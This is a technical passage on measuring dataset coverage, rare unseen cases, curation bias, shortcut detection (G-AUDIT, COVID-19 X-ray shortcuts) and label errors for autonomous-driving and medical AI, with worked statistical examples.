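A dataset can reach 100% coverage on a list that omits important conditions. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, analysed highD, a public collection of drone videos of German motorways. They combined 10 categories of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in, with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their formula requires n examples of each combination:

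Coverage(n) = average over all combinations of min(n, number of examples) / n

HighD scored 100% for n = 10. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the score would be the same if every video was recorded on a dry afternoon.

Hazard analysis adds conditions by starting from the accident. If the hazard is a car driving past a stop sign, the engineer asks what could cause this and adds each answer to the grid. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. A car should stop and later drive on, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman points out that any respectable dataset contains people, poles and stop signs. To separate these cases, the grid needs a dimension for what supports the sign, with levels for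 a fixed pole, a person's hand, a school bus and perhaps a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it.

Koopman also reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow. An engineer who added rain to the grid would still miss the problem if the rainy images showed only people in dark coats.

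Other conditions come from the vehicle's job. Kroth and colleagues start from what a city lorry has to do and derive situations such as meeting a bus in a street so narrow that the two vehicles' mirrors could touch. They also pay particular attention to speeds below 10 km/h, because many difficult manoeuvres are slow.

Accident research is another source. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks driving data against 95 types of conflict from a large American study of people driving cars fitted with recording equipment. In one type, a driver swerves to avoid an object and hits another vehicle. People label clips of about ten seconds with the conflicts they contain, and models trained on these labels then label the rest. The list describes the accidents and near misses of human drivers, so it may omit mistakes that only a machine would make, such as failing to detect a person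 because of their yellow coat.

### How common could an unseen situation be?

Suppose an engineer searches a dataset for wheelchair users and finds none. If p is the probability that a scene contains one, and the n scenes are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer can look for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

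For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 30,000 independent scenes contain no wheelchair users, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that wheelchair users appear in fewer than about 1 scene in 10,000. If they were more common, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%. The same calculation can be used to decide how much data to collect. For a 95% chance of getting at least one example of an event that occurs in 1 of 10,000 scenes, the engineer needs about 30,000 scenes. A single example is of little use for training or testing, and a 95% chance of at least ten examples requires about 157,000 scenes.

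A large fleet can often meet an event that is rare per mile. If a team records 10,000 miles without a certain event, the event could still occur up to three times per 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, could meet it up to 600 times a week.

### How much is unseen altogether?

The 3/n bound applies to one event that the engineer can name. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the combined probability of all the types that have not yet appeared:

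P(unseen) ≈ N₁/n

N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among n samples. If a dataset of 10,000 scenes contains 40 types of obstacle that each appear once, the estimate is 40/10,000 = 0.4%, so about 1 future scene in 250 will contain a new type.

This works because each scene in the dataset can be treated as if it were the next one collected. Its obstacle would be new to someone who had seen all the other scenes only if none of them contained it. That is true of 40 of the 10,000 scenes, so the next scene should have about a 40 in 10,000 chance of containing a new obstacle.

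The estimate does not show what the unseen types are or how dangerous they are. For example, the 0.4% could be plastic bags or children on sledges.

### How much data would fill every cell?

The number of samples needed to fill a grid is known as the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of coupons by buying packets at random. Suppose that the 16,856 road-sign cells are equally likely. When k cells are still empty, the next image fills one with probability k/16,856, which takes 16,856/k images on average. Adding up these waits gives the total:

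16,856 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16,856) ≈ 174,000

Filling the first half of the cells takes about 12,000 images, while filling the last ten takes about 49,000. The total is higher for real data because the cells are not equally likely. A valid cell that occurs in one image in a million takes a million images on average to fill.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios to sort them into categories of similar traffic that no person had defined. Three versions of the network produced 64, 128 and 253 categories. The team then added an imaginary category that the dataset lacked, gave it a small probability, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios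 they needed for 95% confidence, next to the 3/p calculation for the imaginary category alone.

| Probability of the imaginary category | 3/p | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the bottom row, the imaginary category is so rare that it almost entirely determines the result. In the top row, the result rises from 3,853 to 29,986 when the number of categories doubles, because some of the 128 categories are rarer than 1 in 1,000. A category with one of the 9,841 scenarios has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10,000, so by the 3/p calculation it needs roughly 30,000 scenarios.

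By these figures, the training set is large enough only for 64 categories and an unseen category with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Using fewer categories reduces the amount of data needed but can group dissimilar situations together, and Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to determine the right number. They had also balanced the data so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. These manoeuvres are not equally common on a motorway, so the category probabilities apply only to the balanced dataset.

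### Blind-spot mass

A type that appears once or twice is not missing, but a model may still have too few examples to learn it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure that includes such types. They divide operation into states x, each with a probability P(x), and choose a minimum number of examples, τ:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states with fewer than τ examples

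With τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a state with no examples, which Good–Turing estimates. Overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-supported states + B × accuracy in the others

If B is 10% and a model is right 98% of the time in well-supported states but 60% of the time in other states, its overall accuracy is 94.2%. Its accuracy on a test set with only well-supported states would be 98%.

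Pal and colleagues calculated B(5) for 1,674 five-second recordings from body-worn movement sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. In the sensor data, a state combined an activity with finely divided levels of sensor tilt and movement. In the hospital data, a state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. B(5) was about 95% for both, and they conclude that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

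Their results support a narrower conclusion. Although they present the measure as a Good–Turing method, they calculated these figures by taking each state's share of the sample as its probability. A state that never appeared then has a probability of zero, so the figures leave out missing cases. For the hospital data, 95% means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising with so few patients and so many possible diagnoses.

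The result also depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. The sensor data contain more than 120 recordings each of walking and of falling forwards, and these activities look rare only after they are divided by tilt and movement. When Pal and colleagues increased the number of states in a public sensor dataset from 14 to 44 and then 78, the blind-spot mass rose although the data had not changed. The measure can still help an engineer compare two datasets using the same states, or find the states that contribute most to it. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each state by its risk, so that a shortage of recorded falls counts for more than a shortage of recorded walking.

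### The heavy-tail argument

Developers can respond to surprises by driving, recording what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cases to show why this may not be enough. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

In one case there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The developers see each type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other case there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The developers see about 1% of them. If they fix all of these, 99% of the risk remains, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because many rare events together account for much of the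 probability.

The developers would record about 1,000 surprises in either case, but they could use Good–Turing to tell the cases apart. With 100 types, almost every type would have appeared several times, so N₁ would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a type seen only once, so the developers could expect about 99% of future surprises to be of a new type.

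Koopman did not measure how heavy the tail is on real roads, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. In his later article, he argues that by employing remote assistants to help when a car is unsure, companies have in practice accepted that they cannot catch every unusual case. He adds that developers need to catch only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. His imaginary cases also assume that every fix works, which he doubts, citing Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses.

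If the tail is heavy, collecting more data cannot be the only safeguard. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls for vehicles that can detect when they encounter something unexpected and remain safe. This is difficult for learned models because they tend to be overconfident in these situations.

### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that the data are independent samples from the operational domain, which is rarely true of a reused dataset. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so 30,000 frames recorded at 30 frames a second cover less than 17 minutes of driving. Repeated frames can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. If every obstacle stays in view for at least two frames, no type appears exactly once, so N₁ is zero and the estimated chance of meeting an unseen type is zero too. Counting separate drives or patients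 instead of images reduces this error but leaves far fewer samples.

Even independent samples may come from the wrong population. If 30,000 scenes from German roads don't include a certain British sign, the 3/n bound limits how common the sign is in Germany, but not in Britain. Similarly, if a medical collection excludes children by rule and contains 100,000 adults, applying the bound to all patients would wrongly put children at no more than 0.003% of them.

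Curation can also distort the estimates. A team that merges rare road signs into one class, as in the stop-sign example, removes types that might have appeared only once. This lowers the Good–Turing estimate even though the signs on the road are as varied as before.

The formulas also count only the categories that a person or a clustering program has defined. If a dataset has one label for all pedestrians, a person on crutches is counted as another pedestrian, not as a new type. de Gelder and colleagues looked for situations outside their categories by checking how much of each recording belonged to at least one category. About 25% of the moments in highD belonged to none, and adding a category for vehicles with no vehicle ahead would have covered these. The check is limited to what highD's drones filmed, so if no wrong-way driver passed below them, it would not reveal that such a case was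 missing.

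## How do curation choices bias a dataset?

Even a dataset with no missing cases can give a misleading error rate, because its curators decide how much of each situation it contains. Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images wrong. Day and night are slices of the data, meaning subsets that share a condition. The average error is the sum over all slices of frequency times error:

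average error = f₁ × e₁ + f₂ × e₂ + … + fₖ × eₖ

Suppose a detector has an error rate of 1% in daytime and 10% at night. If 95% of the images in a dataset show daytime, its average error rate on the dataset is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. For a car that does half its driving at night, the same detector's average is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, nearly four times as high. Engineers call such a difference between the conditions in the dataset and those in operation a distribution shift.

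### Choosing the sources

Curators first decide where the data come from, and a model then learns whatever is particular to those places. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, built a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested it in six independent health systems. They found that its performance was likely to deteriorate at a new site because risk factors differ between patient populations. A test set from the original hospital cannot reveal this. Developers can recover some of the lost performance with local data. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, describes a model that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there. Narrow sourcing is common, and *State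 of abdominal CT datasets* reports selection bias in 57% of the datasets it assessed.

The source of the data can also determine how severe the cases are. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a public collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays gathered from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Published X-rays may be more likely to show signs of the disease than X-rays of everyone who tests positive, so a model could do well on them and then miss milder cases in a clinic.

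### Filtering and removing poor samples

Curators rarely keep everything a source provides. Suppose a team building a pedestrian dataset keeps only frames with at least one pedestrian, to save annotators' time. The team can then measure how many pedestrians a detector misses, but not how often it reports one on an empty road. At 30 frames a second, one false detection per 1,000 empty frames comes to one about every 33 seconds. If the car's software acted on single frames, passengers would notice the needless braking.

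Quality checks can remove images of one class far more often than another. *Point of Care Image Analysis for COVID-19* (2020) describes a collection of 2,426 chest X-rays from 1,384 patients, 360 of whom had COVID-19, the disease the model was meant to detect. The team excluded 101 images because they showed the patient from the side or contained rectangular artefacts. COVID-19 patients made up 26% of the group but supplied 98 of the excluded images. Part of the difference may arise because these patients had more X-rays each.

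If the discarded images are also the difficult ones, removing them raises the test score without improving the deployed system. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in sharp images and 30% in blurred ones, and one image in ten is blurred in operation. A test set without blurred images gives a miss rate of 2%, while the rate on the road is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A car has to act on the view it has, but a hospital system can apply the same quality check in use and request another X-ray when an image fails. The score on the filtered test set is then fair for the images that pass, provided the developers also report how many fail and which patients they come from.

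### Balancing the classes

Medical curators often include equal numbers of sick and healthy patients so that a model has enough examples of both. This changes the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, and with it the meaning of a positive result. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. For a prevalence p it is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

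A test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 95% on a balanced dataset. If a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, the test flags 95 of the 100 sick people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of its 590 positive results are then correct, or about 16%, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. With so many false alarms, staff may stop taking positive results seriously.

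*Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury* reports that one of its models, a random forest, had a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 70% and a PPV of 69% on a dataset with 1,423 patients in each class. In the study's second group of patients, 334 of 1,331 (about 25%) had kidney injury. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would be 43% in that group and 11% at a prevalence of 5%.

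Prevalence also complicates comparisons between groups of patients, since a group with less disease will have a lower PPV even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every group. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* therefore adjusted its scores to a common prevalence before comparing men and women. After this correction, neither of its two models showed a problem transferring between the sexes.

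### Balanced classes, unbalanced population

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed its kidney-injury model from the records of US veterans, which is why 93.6% of the patients were men. A curator could balance the classes by drawing 50,000 hospital stays with kidney injury and 50,000 without from such records. If women were equally common in both classes, they would still account for only about 6,400 of the 100,000 stays. A model that missed 10% of injuries in men and 40% in women would miss 11.9% of the injuries in this dataset, but 25% in a hospital where half the patients with kidney injury were women.

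DeepMind acknowledged in its paper that the model did worse for women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. A University of Michigan team later rebuilt parts of the model and measured the gap with the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the most severe stage of kidney injury, the AUC was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women.

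Adding more data from women seems the obvious remedy, but when the Michigan team tried it, the gap between men and women narrowed only at the team's own hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the team had records of 278,813 stays in veterans' hospitals and 165,359 at its own hospital, where the sexes were more evenly represented. The team added ten decision trees, built using the Michigan data, to the 160 in its rebuilt model. Results at Michigan improved, but among veterans the gap grew slightly, with the model scoring just under 0.83 for men and around 0.69 for women.

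The team also matched women at the two health systems on their characteristics and still found a difference in performance. It concluded that a shortage of women in the data could not fully explain the difference, and suspected that veterans' hospitals care for men and women differently. If so, the records differ by sex, and changing which records are included would not remove that difference.

Other studies found gaps that don't show up in simple counts. Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, trained a classifier on skin images from a fairly balanced set of patients. Its AUC was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across groups defined by age and sex. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) describes hospital data in which the sexes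 were about equally represented overall but not within particular racial and ethnic groups.

A threshold chosen for the whole population can add to the bias. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Researchers set each model's threshold to give 20% false positives overall. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the models performed 10.7–11.6% worse for Black patients than the average across groups.

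### Choosing the label categories

The categories curators choose determine which answers a model can give. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* describes ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. Its training images cover eight diagnoses, but its test images also include 2,047 of an "unknown" type. A model that can only choose among the eight diagnoses gets all of these wrong, which limits its accuracy on the 8,238 test images to 75%. Few test sets include such a category, so this failure usually appears only once the model is in use, when a patient with an unlisted condition receives a confident wrong diagnosis.

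Merging categories can hide a dangerous error. Suppose 80% of the malignant images in a test set show basal cell carcinoma and 20% show melanoma, which is usually more dangerous. A model that finds 95% of the carcinomas and 60% of the melanomas finds 88% of the malignant lesions, and the combined figure doesn't show that it misses 40% of the melanomas. Curators often have to merge or drop categories because their sources use different ones. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* could compare its sources on only four shared diagnoses.

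Labels sometimes measure something other than what the system is meant to assess. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed, and systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism datasets in which the label comes from a screening questionnaire, not a doctor's diagnosis. In the data on toddlers, a fixed rule derives the label from the same answers given to the model as input. A model can score perfectly by learning this rule, yet be no better than the questionnaire at recognising autism. Test data labelled the same way cannot reveal either problem, even if the labels contain no annotation mistakes.

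### Merging sources: the COVID-19 X-rays

Merging datasets can introduce shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but don't reliably predict it in operation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trying to detect the disease on chest X-rays had few images of it, so they commonly took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another.

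DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this approach. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from the collection gathered from publications and websites, and their negatives came from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering or the way patients stood, therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. A model that only recognised the source would classify every image correctly, including test images held back from the same merged data, but it would have no basis for a diagnosis at a new hospital. The problem persists when source and diagnosis coincide only partly. If 90% of positives and 10% of negatives come from one source, recognising that source gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity without using any signs of disease.

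The models did very well on held-back images from the merged data, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether the models' complexity explained the drop, but simpler models lost as much. A gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so the problem was not just that published cases are more obvious.

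They then looked for the shortcuts by mapping the image regions that most influenced each answer. Besides the lungs, the maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that radiographers place beside the body to show left or right. To test the markers' influence, they swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the estimated odds, which suggests the models used differences in how patients were positioned.

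Drawing both classes from one region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained further models on the Spanish data, in which the positives and negatives came from the same area and were published by the same research team. These models also did well on their own test images but badly on images from other sources. The negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

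Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, so testing a model there may not reveal them. The difference in positioning appeared in both the American and the Spanish data. Models could also recognise a patient's sex in both, so if men were more likely to be infected everywhere, a model could use sex to predict infection without detecting signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

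Similar datasets contain other shortcuts. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) describes how another team blacked out the lungs in every image and still got similar results. It also warns of a dataset whose healthy X-rays came from children while most COVID-19 images came from adults, so a model could succeed by estimating age. Such age differences are harder to check for when publishers remove personal details to protect privacy. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (2021) used more than 27,000 public X-rays without COVID-19, none of which included the patient's age or sex.

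Curators can combine sources more carefully. *Point of Care Image Analysis for COVID-19* took its negatives from the same X-ray machines as its positives, though from before the pandemic. *POLCOVID* (2022) collected 4,809 X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from 15 Polish hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four datasets for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three was the Spanish collection from which DeGrave and colleagues took their positives. This doesn't contradict their results, because they took their negatives from a different collection.

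### Splitting into training and test data

A random split puts the same shortcuts in the training and test data, so a model that relies on them can still score well on the test images. Developers can reveal a shortcut that depends on the source by holding back all the data from one hospital or city for testing, but only if that source contains both classes.

Random splitting also causes leakage, in which the same or nearly the same sample appears in both training and test data. HAM10000, one of the collections in ISIC 2019, has 10,015 skin images, but removing repeated images of the same lesion leaves 7,387. If developers randomly assign 80% of the images to training and a test image has one repeat, that repeat has an 80% chance of being in the training data. The model can then recognise the lesion instead of diagnosing it, which it can't do for a new patient. Putting all of a patient's images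 in the same set prevents this.

### Scoring shortcuts with G-AUDIT

Researchers found most of the known shortcuts by inspecting images or models by hand. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) propose a way to search for them before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Their method, G-AUDIT, scores each recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, on how much it helps to predict the label and how well a model can detect it in the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

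The first score, utility, measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the label, and H(Y | A) is the entropy that remains once A is known. Suppose 50 of 100 skin images show malignant lesions, and a ruler appears in 40 of the malignant images and 10 of the benign ones. Before anyone checks for a ruler, the uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. An image with a ruler has an 80% chance of being malignant and one without has a 20% chance, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the utility, which is the difference, is 0.28 bits. Drenkow and colleagues then adjust the utility for chance and for the number of categories, and an attribute that fully determines the label scores 1.

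To measure detectability, the team trains neural networks to predict the attribute from the image. It splits the dataset into parts and predicts the attribute in each part with a network trained on the others, so every image is tested, but never by a network trained on it. The detectability score is the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes.

Detectability is harder to interpret when the disease affects how the image looks, because a network might predict the presence of a ruler by recognising cancer, without being able to see the ruler. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of G-AUDIT. They left the images unchanged but labelled some as having an imaginary mark, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks predicted the mark well above chance, but not when the team measured detectability separately among malignant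 and benign images. G-AUDIT uses this separation for image data.

Separating the data by label would be a mistake when the label depends on the input. For example, suppose wounds and disease are unrelated among all patients, but both can cause death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, so looking only at deaths creates a relationship that doesn't exist in the whole group. In such cases, G-AUDIT measures detectability across all the data.

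Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to three datasets. The first was the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, where the task was to separate malignant from benign lesions. They left out images that were missing any attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
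| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-risk attributes describe the image, not the patient. Height and width have no medical meaning, but they can indicate the camera or clinic. The networks could still predict an image's original size after the team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so standardising the files had not removed the traces of their origin. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the largest risks.

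Drenkow and colleagues did not score rulers, but Pavlak and colleagues had done so for HAM10000 in 2023, using extra public records of which images contained one. They ranked rulers third in order of concern, behind the source of the image and skin colour, and ahead of the purple ink clinicians use to mark skin. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the likely reason for a link between rulers and cancer. A specialist cancer clinic uses rulers to track the growth of tumours, while a general skin clinic uses them less and has a different camera. A model that learned the link could underestimate the risk of a melanoma photographed at home with a phone and no ruler. The article also describes a model that gave 40% more false positives on images with clinicians' skin markings.

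The second dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the note's medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Specialty can still carry information about race and sex, since all the obstetric patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records, labelled by whether the patient died. Many of its most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading.

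Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much attributes with seemingly low utility scores, near 0.05, could harm a model's performance. They added an easily visible artificial mark to the skin images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model at each level. They then tested each model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because in a real clinic the camera used would seldom point to the wrong diagnosis in every image.

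G-AUDIT identifies attributes worth investigating, but it does not show that a given model uses them. Some may be legitimate evidence. For example, ventilator use was highly detectable in the intensive-care data, but doctors would also expect it to be related to death. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to judge each result. The method also cannot score unrecorded attributes, which in many reused datasets include the camera and the clinic. Using several detection methods together helps. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 shortcut-detection methods on artificial data and found that three reported shortcuts where none existed, while requiring at least seven to agree produced no false alarms.

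Once curators know that an attribute serves as a shortcut, they can add or remove images until it is equally common in every class and no longer helps predict the label. Models may still detect the attribute just as easily. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) found that models could identify patients' sex from tissue slides with an average AUC of 0.828, and that training on demographically balanced data lowered this only to 0.822. A model retrained on later data could learn the shortcut again if the attribute is linked to the label in those data.

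### Deliberate bias and how to undo it

A dataset that exactly matched operating conditions would often be poor for safety work because it would contain so few dangerous situations. Over-sampling these situations gives a model more examples to learn from and makes test results for them more precise. Of 1,000 independent test images in the 95/5 mix of day and night, only 50 show night. If the true error rate at night is 10%, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its random deviation) is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. With 500 night images, it falls to 1.3 points.

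The price is that the plain average no longer describes operation. Engineers can correct it by giving each sample in slice s the weight

wₛ = qₛ / fₛ

where qₛ is the slice's share of operation and fₛ is its share of the dataset. Suppose the test set is half day and half night but the car drives at night only 5% of the time. Each daytime image gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each night image 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The plain average of 5.5% then becomes 0.5 × 1.9 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%.

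Reweighting also works in the other direction, but less precisely. Applying the 95/5 test set to a car that does half its driving at night requires a weight of 10 for each night image and about 0.53 for each daytime image. The estimate is again 5.5%, but its standard error is about 2.1 points because only 50 images represent half of all driving. A test set with 500 night images and 500 daytime images would have a standard error of 0.7 points.

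A model's probabilities need a similar correction if it was trained on balanced classes. Suppose such a model gives a patient a 95% chance of disease, which is odds of 19 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds before the model's prediction are 1 to 99, instead of the 1 to 1 in the training data, so the corrected odds are 19 to 99 and the probability is about 16%. The correction assumes that the data on sick patients follow the same pattern in the dataset as in the clinic, and that the data on healthy patients do too.

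Users can correct for curation choices only if curators record how they sampled. If curators kept every night image and one in 19 daytime images, users can give the daytime images 19 times the weight to recover the mix in the original recordings. Users with a different operational domain still need to know how often each slice occurs there.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot correct for a slice with no data. If a dataset has no fog, fₛ is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and there are no fog errors to weight. The engineer can only calculate limits on the overall error. If fog makes up 2% of operation and the average error elsewhere is 1.45%, the overall error is between 1.42% (if the detector is perfect in fog) and 3.42% (if it always fails there). Those limits may be acceptable for an overall average, but they are not evidence that the car is safe in fog.

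The engineer may also not know how often each condition occurs in operation. In the day and night example, the average error is 1% + 9% × q, where q is the share of driving at night. If the engineer knows only that q is between 10% and 50%, the average error is between 1.9% and 5.5%. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly notes, for tissue images, that detecting bias in a whole test set requires a good estimate of how features are distributed in the target population. Without such an estimate, an engineer can require the detector to pass separately in each slice, a requirement that does not depend on how common the slices are.

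Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within a slice is the same in the dataset as in operation. An error rate measured on night images from well-lit city streets is not reliable for unlit country roads, however the images are weighted. Synthetic images have the same weakness. Tian and colleagues warn that generating more examples of a minority group can make the totals look right while the examples are still clinically distorted, and they recommend checking the quality of each group separately.

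The COVID-19 collections combined several of these problems. All the X-rays of infected patients came from publications and websites, and all those of uninfected patients came from the American hospital. Because no source contained both diagnoses, reweighting the images cannot separate the effect of the disease from that of the source. A developer would have to collect new X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same places.

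## How wrong are the labels, and what does that do to a safety claim?

The error rates in the previous section depend on the labels being right. Reweighting changes how much each image counts, but engineers still identify a detector's errors by comparing its answers with the labels. If a label is wrong, they may count a correct answer as an error or miss a real error.

### Label errors and real ambiguity

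In an object detection dataset, a label is usually a box around an object and the name of the object's class. A label is missing if the annotators didn't mark a visible object, and misplaced if the box fits the object badly. A wrong-class label has a well-fitted box but the wrong name, such as "truck" on a bus. Annotators also occasionally draw a box where there is no object.

The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, or IoU:

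IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall, and the label is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 500 pixels and together cover 1,500, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.33. Benchmarks commonly accept a detection only if its IoU with the label is at least 0.5. If a detector drew the correct box, such a benchmark would count the box as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed.

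Annotators can also disagree without making an error. They can look carefully at a blurred figure 60 metres away and still differ about whether it is a person. A soft label can record this disagreement by giving the share of annotators who chose each class. If 8 out of 11 choose "pedestrian", the soft label for that class is 0.73. It hardly matters for safety if annotators disagree about whether a person is walking or riding, since a car must avoid them either way. Doubt about whether the figure is a person at all matters much more, and a single yes-or-no label does not record it.

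### How a missing label hides a missed pedestrian

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom have no label. A detector misses 18 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 60 of the 100 unlabelled ones. The score covers only the labelled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate is 18/900 = 2%. The true rate is 78/1,000 = 7.8%. If the safety requirement is to find at least 95% of pedestrians, this detector passes the test but does not meet the requirement.

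The detector also finds 40 of the unlabelled pedestrians, which the test counts as false alarms. Suppose it raises 60 real false alarms as well. Then 922 of its 982 detections are correct (93.9%), but the test counts only 882 as correct (89.8%). A developer who responds by raising the confidence threshold may make the detector miss more people.

The true miss rate is a weighted average of the rates for labelled and unlabelled pedestrians. The rate is higher for unlabelled pedestrians because distance, shadow and parked cars make people harder to see for both annotators and detectors. If the annotators had skipped people at random, the detector would miss about 2% of the unlabelled pedestrians too, and the measured rate would be about right.

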